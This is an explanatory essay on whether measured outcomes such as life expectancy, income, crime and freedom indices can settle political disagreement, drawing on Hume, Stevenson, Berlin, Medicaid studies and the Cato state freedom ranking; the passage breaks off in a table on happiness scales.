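# Whether Health, Prosperity and Other Measured Outcomes Can Settle Political Disagreement

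## What must be added to outcome figures to reach a verdict

An outcome statistic is a measured fact about how people fare, such as life expectancy, median income or the homicide rate. Governments and international bodies publish many such figures, and people use them to argue that one policy, party or government is better than another. For example, a minister may defend a budget with growth figures, or a columnist may rank American states by life expectancy. Part of their appeal is that anyone can look them up, which isn't possible for a question such as whether a society is just. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about how far such figures can support a political conclusion.

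The everyday version is short. People under this government live longer and earn more than people under that one, so this government's policies are better. The figures may be perfectly accurate, and the conclusion still does not follow until someone adds at least five premises:

1. The policies caused the difference. A country may owe its long lives to wealth or habits that were there before the government took office.
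2. The statistics are good measures. Average income can rise while most households earn what they earned before.
3. Health and prosperity are the right criteria, a criterion being a kind of outcome or consideration that counts for or against a policy. Someone who also cares about liberty will want to know what happened to it.
4. The figures cover everyone with standing, that is, everyone whose outcomes count in the assessment. National statistics usually leave out foreigners and people not yet born.
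5. The gains outweigh any losses. That takes weights, which fix how much one criterion, or one person's outcome, counts relative to another.

People who find the argument obvious have usually supplied all five without noticing.

### Three policies and a reversal

Weights are probably the easiest of these to overlook, and a small example isolates them. Suppose that all parties already agree on causes, measures, criteria and standing. An analyst has scored three policies from 0 to 10 on health, prosperity and liberty, and nobody disputes the scores. The usual way to turn three scores into one is a weighted sum:

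V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a policy's scores on health, prosperity and liberty, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the corresponding weights, which add up to 1.

| Policy | Health | Prosperity | Liberty | V with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | V with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

With a weight of 0.6 on health, policy A gets 5.4 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 7.2 and beats B, which gets 3.6 + 1.4 + 1.6 = 6.6. With equal weights, A gets 6 and B gets 7. Policy C comes last both times. Changing the weights reverses the order of A and B even though the facts about the policies stay the same. Supporters of A can therefore correctly cite its health score while supporters of B correctly cite its scores on the other two outcomes.

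### Six places to disagree

In real disputes, people seldom disagree only about the weights. Robert and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, distinguish six sources of policy disagreement. Three (scope, model and estimate) concern how the world works, which economists call positive questions, and the other three (standing, criteria and weights) concern values.

Scope is the part of the world that an analyst tries to understand. In 2009 the US government paid drivers to trade in old cars for more efficient ones, under a programme nicknamed Cash for Clunkers. Most analyses left out the environmental damage from building the new cars and scrapping the old ones. Even a reader who cared only about the environment might therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

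A model describes the mechanisms at work, and a single market imperfection can reverse its prediction. The standard example is the minimum wage. In the textbook competitive labour market, a legal minimum above the going wage reduces employment. But in a town with one dominant employer, which can hold wages down by hiring fewer people, a modest minimum can raise employment. Two economists may disagree about which model fits the same town.

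Economists who share a model can still disagree about the numbers in it. The minimum-wage debate, for example, depends partly on an elasticity, the percentage by which the supply of labour changes when wages rise by 1 percent. Different data sets and statistical methods give different estimates of it.

Robert and Zeckhauser illustrate disagreements over standing and criteria with the fight over US health insurance reform in 2009 and 2010. Whether the reform should cover immigrants without legal status was a question of standing, that is, whether outcomes for them counted at all. Legislators also disagreed over criteria, specifically whether the assessment should consider the size and role of the public sector as well as the reform's effects on patients and premiums. Figures on insurance coverage could not have resolved that disagreement.

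The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, illustrates the need for weights. Stern held that future generations matter as much as the present one, so he discounted their welfare only slightly, to allow for the remote chance that humanity dies out. He also adjusted for the greater wealth he expected them to have. Critics objected sharply, and some economists argue that the right rate should be measured from interest rates or from how people trade present against future in their own lives. At a rate of 2 percent a year, a harm a hundred years away counts for about a seventh of the same harm today; at 0.1 percent, it counts for about nine tenths. Two analysts with identical climate forecasts can therefore disagree about whether to adopt an expensive policy solely because they use different discount rates.

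The six headings differ slightly from the five premises above. The causal premise splits into scope, model and estimate, while the choice of measures falls mostly under criteria, where Robert and Zeckhauser ask, for instance, whether to judge a policy by proximate or ultimate outcomes. They expect weights to cause the most frequent disagreements, because they think people differ less in what they value than in how they trade one valued thing against another. They also find these disagreements hard to spot, since an analyst can use a set of weights without saying so.

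They recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the assessment with different weights and reporting how far the weights must change to reverse the conclusion. In the example, A leads B by 3 points on health and trails by 2 on prosperity and 4 on liberty, so the difference between their weighted totals is 3w₁ − 2w₂ − 4w₃. If prosperity and liberty share the remaining weight equally, A wins when health carries more than half of the total weight. Two people who give health weights of 0.6 and 0.9 would therefore both favor A despite their different weights, while someone who gives it 0.4 would favor B.

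Disputes about facts and disputes about values can be mistaken for each other. Kautilya, an ancient Indian strategist, declared material well-being the supreme goal of life, while the later king Ashoka put spiritual good first. Much of this apparent difference in values was about means, because Kautilya's reason was that spiritual good depends on material well-being. Conversely, advocates have a motive to present a difference in values as a difference over data, because it is hard to talk people out of their values. Robert and Zeckhauser suggest asking, as a rough test, what evidence would favour one side over the other. If nobody can name any, the apparent dispute about models may be a dispute about values.

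### From "is" to "ought"

The analyst could not have learned from further research on policies A and B to give health a weight of 0.6. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the general reason in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he observed that moral writers begin with statements about what is the case and then move, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell states the thesis now named after Hume, that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions. To get from "People live longer under this government" to "Its policies are better, and others ought to copy them," someone has to add a normative premise.

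Hume's thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is" fails as a claim about logic unless it is qualified. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, Pigden (2025) retells a counterexample that the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published in 1960. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot, since an either-or statement is true whenever one half is. If this either-or statement is normative, an "ought" has followed from an "is". If it is not normative, then it and the descriptive premise that tea-drinking is not common in England together entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, so an "ought" has again followed from purely descriptive premises.

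Russell repairs the thesis by proving a more limited version of it. Roughly, changing the standard of what is ideal can make a true normative statement false, but it never changes the truth value of a descriptive one. If some change of standard makes a normative conclusion false, any true descriptive premises stay true, so they cannot have entailed it. The reversal of A and B follows the same pattern, since changing the weights turns "A is better than B" from true to false while the scores stay the same.

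Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that a government cannot do something entails that it is not the case that it ought to. Russell's version has an exception clause that allows such inferences. Facts alone may therefore rule out an impossible policy, but this does not help in choosing between A and B if both are feasible.

Hume's gap means only that the weights cannot be derived from outcome statistics alone. It does not follow that value judgements are mere opinion. Pigden points out that the same kind of proof shows that statements about the past never entail substantive statements about the future, yet nobody concludes that statements about the future are neither true nor false. Theories about the nature of value judgements disagree on whether any weights are correct, and Hume's gap does not settle that question.

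### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson approached Hume's gap between premises and conclusions by looking at how people disagree. In an essay written in 1941, which opens his collection *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963), he distinguished two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to let the other's stand. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and again neither is content to let the other's stand.

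Stevenson's main example is a union that demands higher wages from a company that refuses. The two sides may disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. They also disagree in attitude, and Stevenson thought this disagreement governs the argument by determining which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will accept that this is true and still demand higher wages. Likewise, a good liberty score is no argument for policy B to a listener who gives liberty no weight.

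People who agree on all the facts can still disagree in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes two medical researchers who agree that one treatment may cure one disease and a second treatment another, but who have money to develop only one of them. They disagree about which disease to fund. More data on how well the treatments work may not settle this, since the researchers already agree about that.

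Stevenson thought evidence could help resolve disputes about value, because people often change their attitudes when they change their beliefs. A child, for example, stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. But he claimed that science resolves such disputes only to the extent that shared beliefs lead to shared attitudes. Whether they do is a psychological question, and he saw no good grounds for assuming that they always do. Differences in temperament, upbringing or social position might leave two people with different attitudes even if both knew the complete scientific truth.

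The economist Milton Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, was far more hopeful. He judged that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences, and that progress in economics could in principle remove such disagreements. He thought differences in basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight," were less important. His example was again the minimum wage. He argued that supporters and opponents both want workers to earn a living wage, but disagree about whether a legal minimum reduces poverty or adds to it by putting people out of work. He allowed that people who agreed on a policy's economic consequences might still disagree about the policy, because they could differ about its political or social consequences.

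In this example, Friedman's conjecture is that the supporters of A and B mostly share their weights and disagree about the scores. That would be enough to explain their disagreement. If the weight on health stays at 0.6 but A scores 7 on health instead of 9, A's total falls from 7.2 to 6.0, below B's 6.6. Someone who knows only that one person prefers A and another prefers B cannot tell whether they disagree about that health score or about the weight on it.

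Robert and Zeckhauser, by contrast, hold that differences in values strongly influence most policy debates. They cite the US Senate's complete split along party lines over health reform, which they think disputes about elasticities could not have produced. This evidence is fairly weak because party loyalty can produce the same split, as they partly concede. Friedman said his own judgement was a factual claim to be accepted or rejected on the evidence, and researchers have since tested it with surveys.

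### Two senses of "settle"

Whether outcome figures can settle a political disagreement depends on whether settling it means proving one side right or bringing the sides to agree. Friedman expected proof to lead to agreement. Once economists established what a minimum wage does, people who already shared a goal would converge on a policy. If Stevenson is right, either can happen without the other. The company in his example might grant the raise while still disputing the cost of living, which would end the argument without proving anything. A flawless study might also prove one side's prediction correct while the other side continues to oppose the policy for other reasons.

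Robert and Zeckhauser stress that governments can make a decision without resolving the disagreement behind it, and that people who cannot agree on values may still find a compromise that benefits both sides. In their account of US welfare reform, agreement played a larger part than proof. For decades researchers produced better studies, and each side used the results to argue its own case. Then President Clinton came to share congressional Republicans' goal of "a hand up, not a hand out", and a major reform followed in 1996. Some people still rejected that goal, and the research had not shown that they were wrong.

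## Whether a good outcome shows that a policy worked

The everyday argument starts from a causal claim: a government's policies produced the good figures. The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. People can only observe a gap between two places or two periods, which has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the policy + background gap

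The background gap is the difference in outcomes that would have existed even without the difference in policy. In 2017 life expectancy was 81.6 years in Hawaii and 74.6 in West Virginia, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *New Research Points to Potential Opportunities for States to Improve Life Expectancy* (2020). Crediting Hawaii's laws with all seven years assumes that the background gap is zero.

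A good outcome rarely shows that a policy worked. First-generation immigrants to the United States tend to live longer than other residents, so a state that attracts them looks healthier whatever its laws. People who move between states are still affected by their old state's policies. In some states, people already lived longer before the policy began. A cigarette tax may take years to reduce deaths from heart disease, and by then another party may be in office to take the credit. An oil-price spike can also hurt growth under a government that did nothing to cause it.

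Policies also come in bundles. *The Newest Federalism and Population Health* (Montez and Grumbach, 2026) compares Massachusetts and Tennessee on 13 social policies, including the minimum wage, the cigarette tax and paid sick leave. The two states differed on four of these policies in 1980 and on 11 in 2023. Even if these policies explained the whole difference in health between the two states, the comparison could not show which policies mattered.

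### Growth under Democratic and Republican presidents

*Presidents and the US Economy* (Blinder and Watson, 2016) is the best-known attempt to explain such a gap, in this case in economic growth. It covers sixteen presidential terms, from Harry Truman's elected term to Barack Obama's first. The economy grew by an average of 4.33 percent a year under Democrats and 2.54 percent under Republicans, a gap of 1.79 percentage points. Over a four-year term, those rates produce total growth of 18.5 percent and 10.6 percent. Of the 49 quarters of recession, 41 fell under Republicans.

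Sixteen terms is a small sample, so Blinder and Watson checked how easily chance could produce such a gap. There are 11,440 ways to label seven of the terms Democratic and nine Republican, and only 146 of them give a gap larger than the real one. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Its size is less certain, because it is about half as large if one compares median quarters instead of averages, and it shrinks as the sample moves forward in time. Between 1875 and 1947, the Democratic advantage came entirely from Franklin Roosevelt's years in office.

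They then went through the possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What Blinder and Watson found |
|---|---|
| Party in control of Congress | Almost no difference: 3.47 percent growth under Democrats, 3.35 under Republicans |
| Inherited conditions | These favoured Republicans, who took over after a year of 4.25 percent growth on average, against 1.94 for Democrats |
| Upturns that were already on the way | Since 1969, forecasters expected about the same first-year growth under both parties (3.1 and 3.2 percent); the economy delivered 3.5 under Democrats and 1.0 under Republicans |
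| Korean War | Leaving out Truman's term and Eisenhower's first reduces the gap to 1.43 points |
| Oil shocks | About 0.5 points of the gap |
| Productivity | Between 0.05 and 0.5 points, depending on the measure |
| Tax, spending and interest-rate policy | None of the gap; if anything, these slightly favoured growth under Republicans |

Oil, productivity and defence spending together account for up to 56 percent of the gap. For the years after 1963, when the gap was smaller, oil, productivity and growth in Europe account for up to 69 percent. Blinder and Watson call the rest a mystery.

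Democrats can't claim the unexplained part of the growth gap as a policy success, since it is only what remained after the listed factors and could include luck or unmeasured causes. Republicans can't dismiss the explained part as luck either, because foreign policy may have caused some of the oil shocks, and many kinds of policy affect productivity. The study is also little help to someone deciding how to vote. Blinder and Watson found that adding the president's party to a standard growth forecast would have improved it only trivially, because forecasters at the time would have had too few terms to estimate the gap. The Breakthrough Institute's *Commanders in Growth?*, a critique of an early version, concluded that the question "lends itself to many answers or none at all." That seems too strong, since several of the tests gave clear negative answers, but it is about right for the part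 that remains unexplained.

### State policies and length of life

American states offer more cases than presidents do, and their policies change at different times. Montez, Beckfield and colleagues (2020) matched life expectancy in each state from 1970 to 2014 with the state's policies in 18 areas. They estimated that American women would live 2.8 years longer, and men 2.1 years, if every state had the health advantages of states with more liberal policies. Liberal policies here are those that expand economic regulation and redistribution, protect marginalised groups or limit the state's power to punish.

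In a follow-up, *U.S. state policy contexts and mortality of working-age adults*, Montez, Mehri and colleagues (2022) studied deaths between the ages of 25 and 64. They scored each state in eight policy areas from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). They compared each state with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between states, such as climate. They also adjusted for unemployment, the share of immigrants and laws on opioids, and tried time lags of up to five years. More liberal policies on guns, labour, taxes, tobacco and the environment were associated with lower death rates, as were more conservative policies on marijuana. In their simulation, there would have been 171,030 fewer deaths in 2019 if every state had fully liberal policies, and 217,635 more if every state had fully conservative ones.

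Montez and colleagues state that their design cannot show whether the policies caused the differences. Comparing a state with itself over time rules out only the influence of factors that stay constant. If a state's industries change at the same time as its laws, the effects of that change may be mistaken for effects of the laws. The researchers raise this possibility to explain their odd finding that stricter environmental policy went with fewer drug deaths. States with lax environmental rules tend to have more mining and construction, whose workers have a high risk of overdose.

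The gun result is even harder to interpret as an effect of the laws. With a five-year lag, the most liberal gun laws were associated with a death rate among women 31.8 percent lower than under the most conservative ones. Guns cause only a small share of women's deaths, so most of a reduction that large would have to come from fewer deaths from other causes, such as heart disease. Montez and colleagues suggest that gun violence damages health through trauma and stress. It seems at least as likely that states with tightening gun laws were also changing in ways that the model left out.

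Health and welfare policy, the area that includes public health insurance, showed no association with deaths once the model included the other seven areas. This is weak evidence against insurance because the score combines 15 policies, including drug tests for welfare recipients, and stops in 2014, the year most states that expanded insurance for poor adults did so. Researchers had to study insurance separately to learn what it does.

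### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon drew names by lottery for a limited number of places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. According to *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, 89,824 people signed up. Because the winners were picked at random, they differed from the losers in health, income and habits only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be.

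Medicaid clearly made it easier to get care and protected people from medical bills. The review *Preventing depression in high-income countries* reports that lottery winners were 10 percent more likely to screen negative for depression in the first year. But researchers who examined about 12,000 people in the Portland area within roughly two years of the lottery found no statistically significant change in blood pressure.

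The study's estimates were too imprecise to show that Medicaid does not improve health. Reason's *Debunking the 100,000 Medicaid Deaths Myth* (2025) points out that the data were compatible with a 19 percent fall in a standard score for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, and also with a rise. Opponents of Medicaid took the result as proof that the program does not improve health, and the commentator Avik Roy wrote in *Forbes* that the study "showed no difference in health outcomes." A later reanalysis in *The High-benefit Approach* found a subgroup whose blood pressure did improve, although searching many subgroups can turn up such a result by chance.

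### Medicaid expansion and deaths

Deaths are even harder to study than blood pressure because few working-age adults die in any given year. *Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2025) therefore links census, tax, insurance and death records for 37 million low-income adults. It relies on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform that let states open Medicaid to nearly all adults with incomes below 138 percent of the poverty line. Many states did so in 2014, while others did so later or not at all.

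States that expanded Medicaid in 2014 already had lower death rates than the rest. A simple comparison would have credited Medicaid with this older difference, so Wyse and Meyer compared the change in deaths in states that expanded with the change over the same years in states that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the expansion, deaths in both groups of states would have followed parallel paths. Nobody can check that directly, but death rates in the two groups had moved together since 2000. Wyse and Meyer also published their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to pick a favorable result.

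Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut deaths among low-income adults by 2.5 percent. If all of the benefit went to people who enrolled because of the expansion, their risk of death fell by about 21 percent (2.5 divided by 0.12). In an earlier draft with the same headline figures, Wyse and Meyer (2023) give margins of error of 0.4 to 4.4 percent for the whole low-income group and 4 to 38 percent for new enrollees. These results are consistent with the Oregon lottery study, whose margin of error was wide enough to include them. About 5 percent of the sample died in twelve years, so a 2.5 percent reduction prevents roughly one death a year among every 10,000 people, an effect the Oregon study was far too small to detect.

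The draft also addresses two common sources of a background gap: people moving away and other changes in the expanding states. At most 14 percent of people left their state between 2010 and 2019, and such moves would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was. To check for other changes, Wyse and Meyer looked at people with incomes of four to six times the poverty line, who had little to gain from the expansion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The numbers don’t add up in new Medicaid paper* objects that deaths fell in this group too, so the main estimate must be too high. The draft reports no statistically significant change in the group's deaths, and subtracting the measured change lowers the estimate for new enrollees from 21 percent to about 18.

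Wyse and Meyer calculate that the expansion saved about 27,400 lives by 2022. It added 28.7 million person-years of coverage at about $5,225 each, or about $150 billion in total. They put the cost at $5.4 million per life saved and $179,000 per year of life. Federal agencies value a life at $10 million to $11 million in cost-benefit analyses, so by that standard the expansion was worth its cost. But the margin of error runs from 4,500 to 50,000 lives, so the cost per life saved could be anywhere from $3 million to $33 million.

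The study soon became part of a political dispute. In June 2025 the law professor Natasha Sarin wrote in the *Washington Post* that planned Medicaid cuts and the end of some insurance subsidies would cause more than 100,000 deaths over ten years, and called this a fact. *Reason* replied that Wyse and Meyer's numbers imply only 3,000 to 37,000 deaths. That calculation looks wrong, because it applies the study's 2.5 percent effect and its margin of error to 16 million people who would all lose their insurance. The 2.5 percent is an average over all low-income adults, most of whom saw no change in coverage. At the study's rate of lives saved per year of coverage, 16 million people going without insurance for ten years would lead to about 150,000 deaths, with a range from 25,000 to 280,000. Sarin's figure was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it wasn't a fact, because the range is so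 wide and some of those 16 million people had higher incomes than anyone in the main sample.

### What the death figures leave open

If further studies confirmed the central estimate and everyone accepted it, that would settle whether Medicaid expansion saves lives, but not whether to expand Medicaid. Tradeoffs' *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly* (2025) quotes the Harvard economist Amitabh Chandra as saying that restricting access might save money but lead to more deaths. Supporters and opponents of expansion could both agree with him and still disagree about how much money to spend to prevent those deaths.

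Reason argues that the same money could have paid for vaccinations, suicide prevention or safer cars, or could have stayed with taxpayers, whose health also tends to improve with income. Researchers could test part of this by comparing deaths under Medicaid with deaths under cash payments of the same value, which neither the Oregon study nor Wyse and Meyer did. If Medicaid prevented more deaths, some opponents would change their minds. Others would still object to the taxes, or to giving the government more control over medicine, and death rates don't measure how much those objections should count.

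The cost per life also leaves out some of Medicaid's benefits. Wyse and Meyer say their estimate is not a full cost-benefit analysis because it excludes better mental health and protection from medical bills, the benefits that the Oregon lottery showed most clearly. Someone who cares mainly about financial security among the poor might support Medicaid even if it saved no lives.

### Narrow answers and broad disputes

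Oregon allocated places in one insurance programme by lottery, but presidents can't be assigned at random. The strongest designs need a single policy that changes for some people and not for others while most other things stay the same. A party in government changes taxes, labour law, gun law and welfare together, usually in places where voters already wanted those changes. Studies of whole policy programmes, such as those by Blinder and Watson and by Montez and colleagues, are therefore closer to what parties argue about but much worse at identifying causes. Montez and colleagues defend the broad approach because "people live more than one policy at a time."

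It is difficult to judge a whole programme by combining studies of its individual policies. Most policies have never had a study as good as the ones on Medicaid, and effects do not always add up. For example, a higher minimum wage may lift some workers above Medicaid's income limit, which would make the combined effect of the two policies different from the sum of their separate effects.

Even a policy that works may barely show in the figures people usually cite. Wyse and Meyer estimate that lack of insurance explains only 5 to 20 percent of the difference in death rates between rich and poor Americans. West Virginia expanded Medicaid in 2014, and three years later it still had the lowest life expectancy in the country.

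## How success is measured, and why the choice is disputed

Even in a perfect study of cause and effect, someone has to choose which outcomes to measure. In Oregon, winning a place in Medicaid improved people's results on a screening test for depression but made no clear difference to their blood pressure. Whether the programme improved health therefore depends partly on what counts as health. Prosperity, safety and liberty also have several reputable measures each, and measures of the same thing can move in opposite directions.

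### Prosperity

Consider a country of five people, with incomes in thousands of dollars:

| | Incomes | Mean | Median | People below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Year 5 | 16, 20, 28, 40, 146 | 50 | 28 | 0 |

Mean income, the total divided by the number of people, rises by a quarter. Median income, that of the person in the middle, falls by about 7 percent. With a fixed poverty line of 15, the poverty rate drops from 20 percent to zero. With a line at 60 percent of the median, the European Union's usual standard, the rate stays at 20 percent because the poorest person earns 16 and the new line is 16.8. The government can truthfully announce rapid growth and the end of poverty, and the opposition can truthfully reply that the typical person is poorer.

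GDP per head, the value of everything a country produces divided by its population, is an average, so it doesn't show who gets the money. It also includes profits that foreign owners take home, which is why Ireland's statisticians publish an adjusted figure.

Each of these measures includes a judgement about people's relative importance. Using the mean treats an extra dollar as equally important whoever receives it. Using the median ignores both the richest person's gain of 46 and the poorest person's gain of 6. Using the poverty rate counts raising someone's income from 14 to 16 as a success, but counts raising it from 5 to 14 as no improvement.

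### Health and safety

Life expectancy is an average too. If half the people in one country die at 40 and half at 80, while everyone in another dies at 60, life expectancy is 60 in both. Researchers writing in The Conversation propose a Human Life Indicator, which adjusts life expectancy for this kind of inequality and would rank the second country higher. They offer it as a replacement for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy with income and education. Denmark drops from fifth place on the UN's list to 27th on theirs, and the United States from joint tenth to 32nd. Unequal lifespans explain only part of these falls, because the new indicator also leaves out income and education, on which both countries do well.

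Healthy life expectancy counts only the years people can expect to spend in good health. If more people develop diabetes in their forties but doctors keep diabetics alive longer, life expectancy can rise while healthy life expectancy falls. Statisticians also have to decide what counts as good health. The World Health Organization's founding definition, "complete physical, mental and social wellbeing", would leave most people with very few healthy years.

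The usual measure of safety is recorded crime, which covers only what victims report and the police write down. If assaults fall from 1,000 to 900, but the share that victims report rises from 40 to 50 percent because they trust the police more, recorded assaults rise from 400 to 450. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has attacked them could detect the fall, but they can't count murders and usually miss people who are homeless or in prison.

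Fear of crime can diverge from both figures. If people are too frightened to go out at night, street robberies may fall because there are fewer people to rob. Fear is also a harm in itself, however poorly it estimates the crime rate, because someone who stays indoors every evening has lost something even if the streets were safe.

Figures can also measure either a level or a change. The City of Rochester's *New Hampshire Again Ranked the Safest State in the Nation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the state's governor, Kelly Ayotte, celebrated a magazine's ranking and cited the repair of the state's "broken bail system". A ranking by level can't show whether the state became safer after the bail reform. On the other hand, a city that cuts its murder rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000 has a better trend than one that stays at 3, but is still far more dangerous.

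Measured success also depends on the period chosen. A government can raise incomes this year by spending less on schools and road repairs, leaving its successors with worse schools and roads.

### Berlin's two concepts of liberty

People disagree about what "liberty" means even before they try to measure it. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in 1958, Berlin (1969) distinguished two senses of the word. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from others. People have positive liberty to the extent that they are their own masters.

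The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of liberty with a driver who turns left and then right through empty streets. She is free in the negative sense because nobody is stopping her. But she is unfree in the positive sense because she is addicted to cigarettes and is hurrying to buy some, even though the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about.

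People who say that the poor aren't free to travel usually mean that the poor lack the ability to do it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Positive Liberty*, the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green held that freedom is more than the absence of restraint. Berlin resisted extending the word to ability in general. A man isn't coerced just because he can't jump ten feet into the air, and Berlin thought that poverty counts as a lack of liberty only if other people's arrangements keep someone poor. Two people who share this definition may therefore disagree about whether a poor man is free because they disagree about why he is poor.

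Berlin thought that other needs sometimes come before liberty. He wrote that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before personal liberty, and that he himself would give up some freedom to prevent widespread misery. But he wanted people to admit that giving up freedom is a loss, because "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice or culture". This is good advice for anyone comparing governments, since an assessment that counts income under both prosperity and liberty counts it twice. Followers of Green can reply that a legal right to see a doctor is of little use to someone who can't pay. Berlin agreed that people need adequate conditions to use their freedom, but he did not regard those conditions as part of freedom.

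Berlin also feared that rulers would abuse the positive sense of liberty by claiming to know what people's "true" selves want and coercing them in the name of their own freedom. Republican theorists such as Philip Pettit criticize the negative sense. A slave whose master is kind may suffer little interference, but Pettit calls the slave unfree because the master can interfere at any time. Berlin accepted that a dictator could in principle leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty. A republican would still give that dictatorship a low score, and would include elections and independent courts in any measure of liberty.

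Berlin opens his lecture by remarking that once people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, which experts or machines can settle. Hardly anyone in politics opposes liberty, but people use the word in such different senses that they have not agreed on an end.

### A freedom ranking of American states

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, publishes a ranking of American states by freedom, which the political scientists William Ruger and Jason Sorens compile from more than 230 policies. In Freedom in the 50 States' *Overall Freedom* (2023), New Hampshire comes first and New York last. Ruger and Sorens start from the principle that people should be free to do what they like with their own lives and property unless they violate someone else's rights. Freedom in the 50 States' *Frequently Asked Questions* traces this view to John Locke, Immanuel Kant and Robert Nozick. Ruger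 and Sorens then weight each policy by its estimated cost to the people whose freedom it restricts.

*Freedom in the 50 States* explains in *State Taxation* how it calculates the share of taxes that counts as lost freedom. It assumes that half of voters are content with current taxes or would pay more, so it halves the total. It halves the total again because the other voters don't want taxes of zero. After two small adjustments, it counts about 27 cents of every tax dollar as lost freedom.

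The second halving looks like an error. Ruger and Sorens assume that voters' preferred tax rates form a bell curve around 9.5 percent of income, with a standard deviation of 2.375 points. On that curve, voters who want lower taxes want them about 1.9 points lower on average, a fifth of what they pay rather than half. Correcting this would reduce the 27 cents to about 11.

In *Personal Freedom*, part of Freedom in the 50 States, Ruger and Sorens describe a problem with adding up costs to victims. They imagine two countries the size of the United States. One has lower taxes, a gain in freedom that they value at $55 billion a year, but it also imprisons 10,000 Zoroastrians for their religion, at a cost of about $600 million. By this method the country that persecutes people is the freer one, which they find absurd. They therefore multiply the weight of fundamental rights in the federal constitution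 by ten, and of rights found only in state constitutions by five, adding that there is "nothing magical about these numbers". In their example, multiplying by ten would raise the cost of the persecution to only $6 billion, and the country would still rank as freer unless the multiplier were above 90. Someone who sees religious liberty as a limit on what governments may do would reject the whole calculation.

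Freedom in the 50 States lists its weights in *How It's Calculated*, so readers can compare its scoring with a different view of liberty.

| Policy | Share of the index | Effect on freedom for Ruger and Sorens | Effect for someone who measures real ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State taxes | 12.5% | Reduce it | Depends on what the taxes pay for |
| Local rent control | 5.3% | Reduces it | Increases it for current tenants, but may reduce it for people looking for a home |
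| High incarceration rate | 3.7% | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Minimum wage | 0.7% | Reduces it | Increases it for workers who get a raise, reduces it for any who lose their jobs |
| Paid family leave | Under 0.01% | Reduces it | Increases it for parents who could not otherwise afford time off |

Ruger and Sorens can score most laws by reading them. Someone measuring people's real ability to act would first have to know what the laws do, which brings back the problems of cause and effect. Even on the negative view of freedom, it is debatable whether some laws should raise or lower a score. The journalist Matt Yglesias objected that an early edition counted a driver's freedom to use a phone as a plus, although such drivers endanger others on the road. A response on Econlib rejected most of his criticisms but accepted this one as fair.

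The choice of components affects how Republican and Democratic states rank. In *Freedom in the Fifty States*, Texas comes last in personal freedom but sixth in economic freedom. The law professor Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Edition of "Freedom in the Fifty States"*, notes that Republican states do better overall partly because economic variables make up about two-thirds of the score. Seven of the top ten states for personal freedom voted for Joe Biden in 2020. Ruger and Sorens leave abortion out of the main ranking because people disagree about whether restricting it reduces or protects freedom. They publish alternative rankings for three positions on the question.

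When the first edition came out, Sorens told the University at Buffalo (2009) that he and Ruger had tried several sets of weights and found the results "quite robust". That is reassuring about the weights, but varying them does not show how the results would change if paid family leave counted as a gain in freedom.

The trend in the ranking's scores also depends heavily on the starting year. If policies that the federal government has taken over are left out, the average state became less free in the 2000s and freer from 2011. With those policies included, the average score in 2022 was almost the same as in 2000.

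Politicians who cite the ranking seldom mention any of this. After the 2023 edition, New Hampshire's then governor, Chris Sununu, said "the proof is in the pudding" and that cutting taxes and regulation makes freedom and the economy flourish, according to the City of Rochester's *State of New Hampshire tops rankings for economic and personal freedoms*. The claim about freedom is partly circular, because state and local taxes make up about a fifth of the index, so cutting them by itself raises a state's freedom score.

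### Life satisfaction as a single measure

One way to avoid choosing among these measures is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and let them decide what matters. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer on a ten-point scale. *A Happy Probability* (2024) notes that Finland came first in 2023 with 7.8. If such averages are sound, voters could judge a government by one number.

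Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that they are not. The answers are ordinal, which means that they put people in order without showing how far apart they are. Suppose two groups answer a survey with three options:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Group B | 30% | 35% | 35% |

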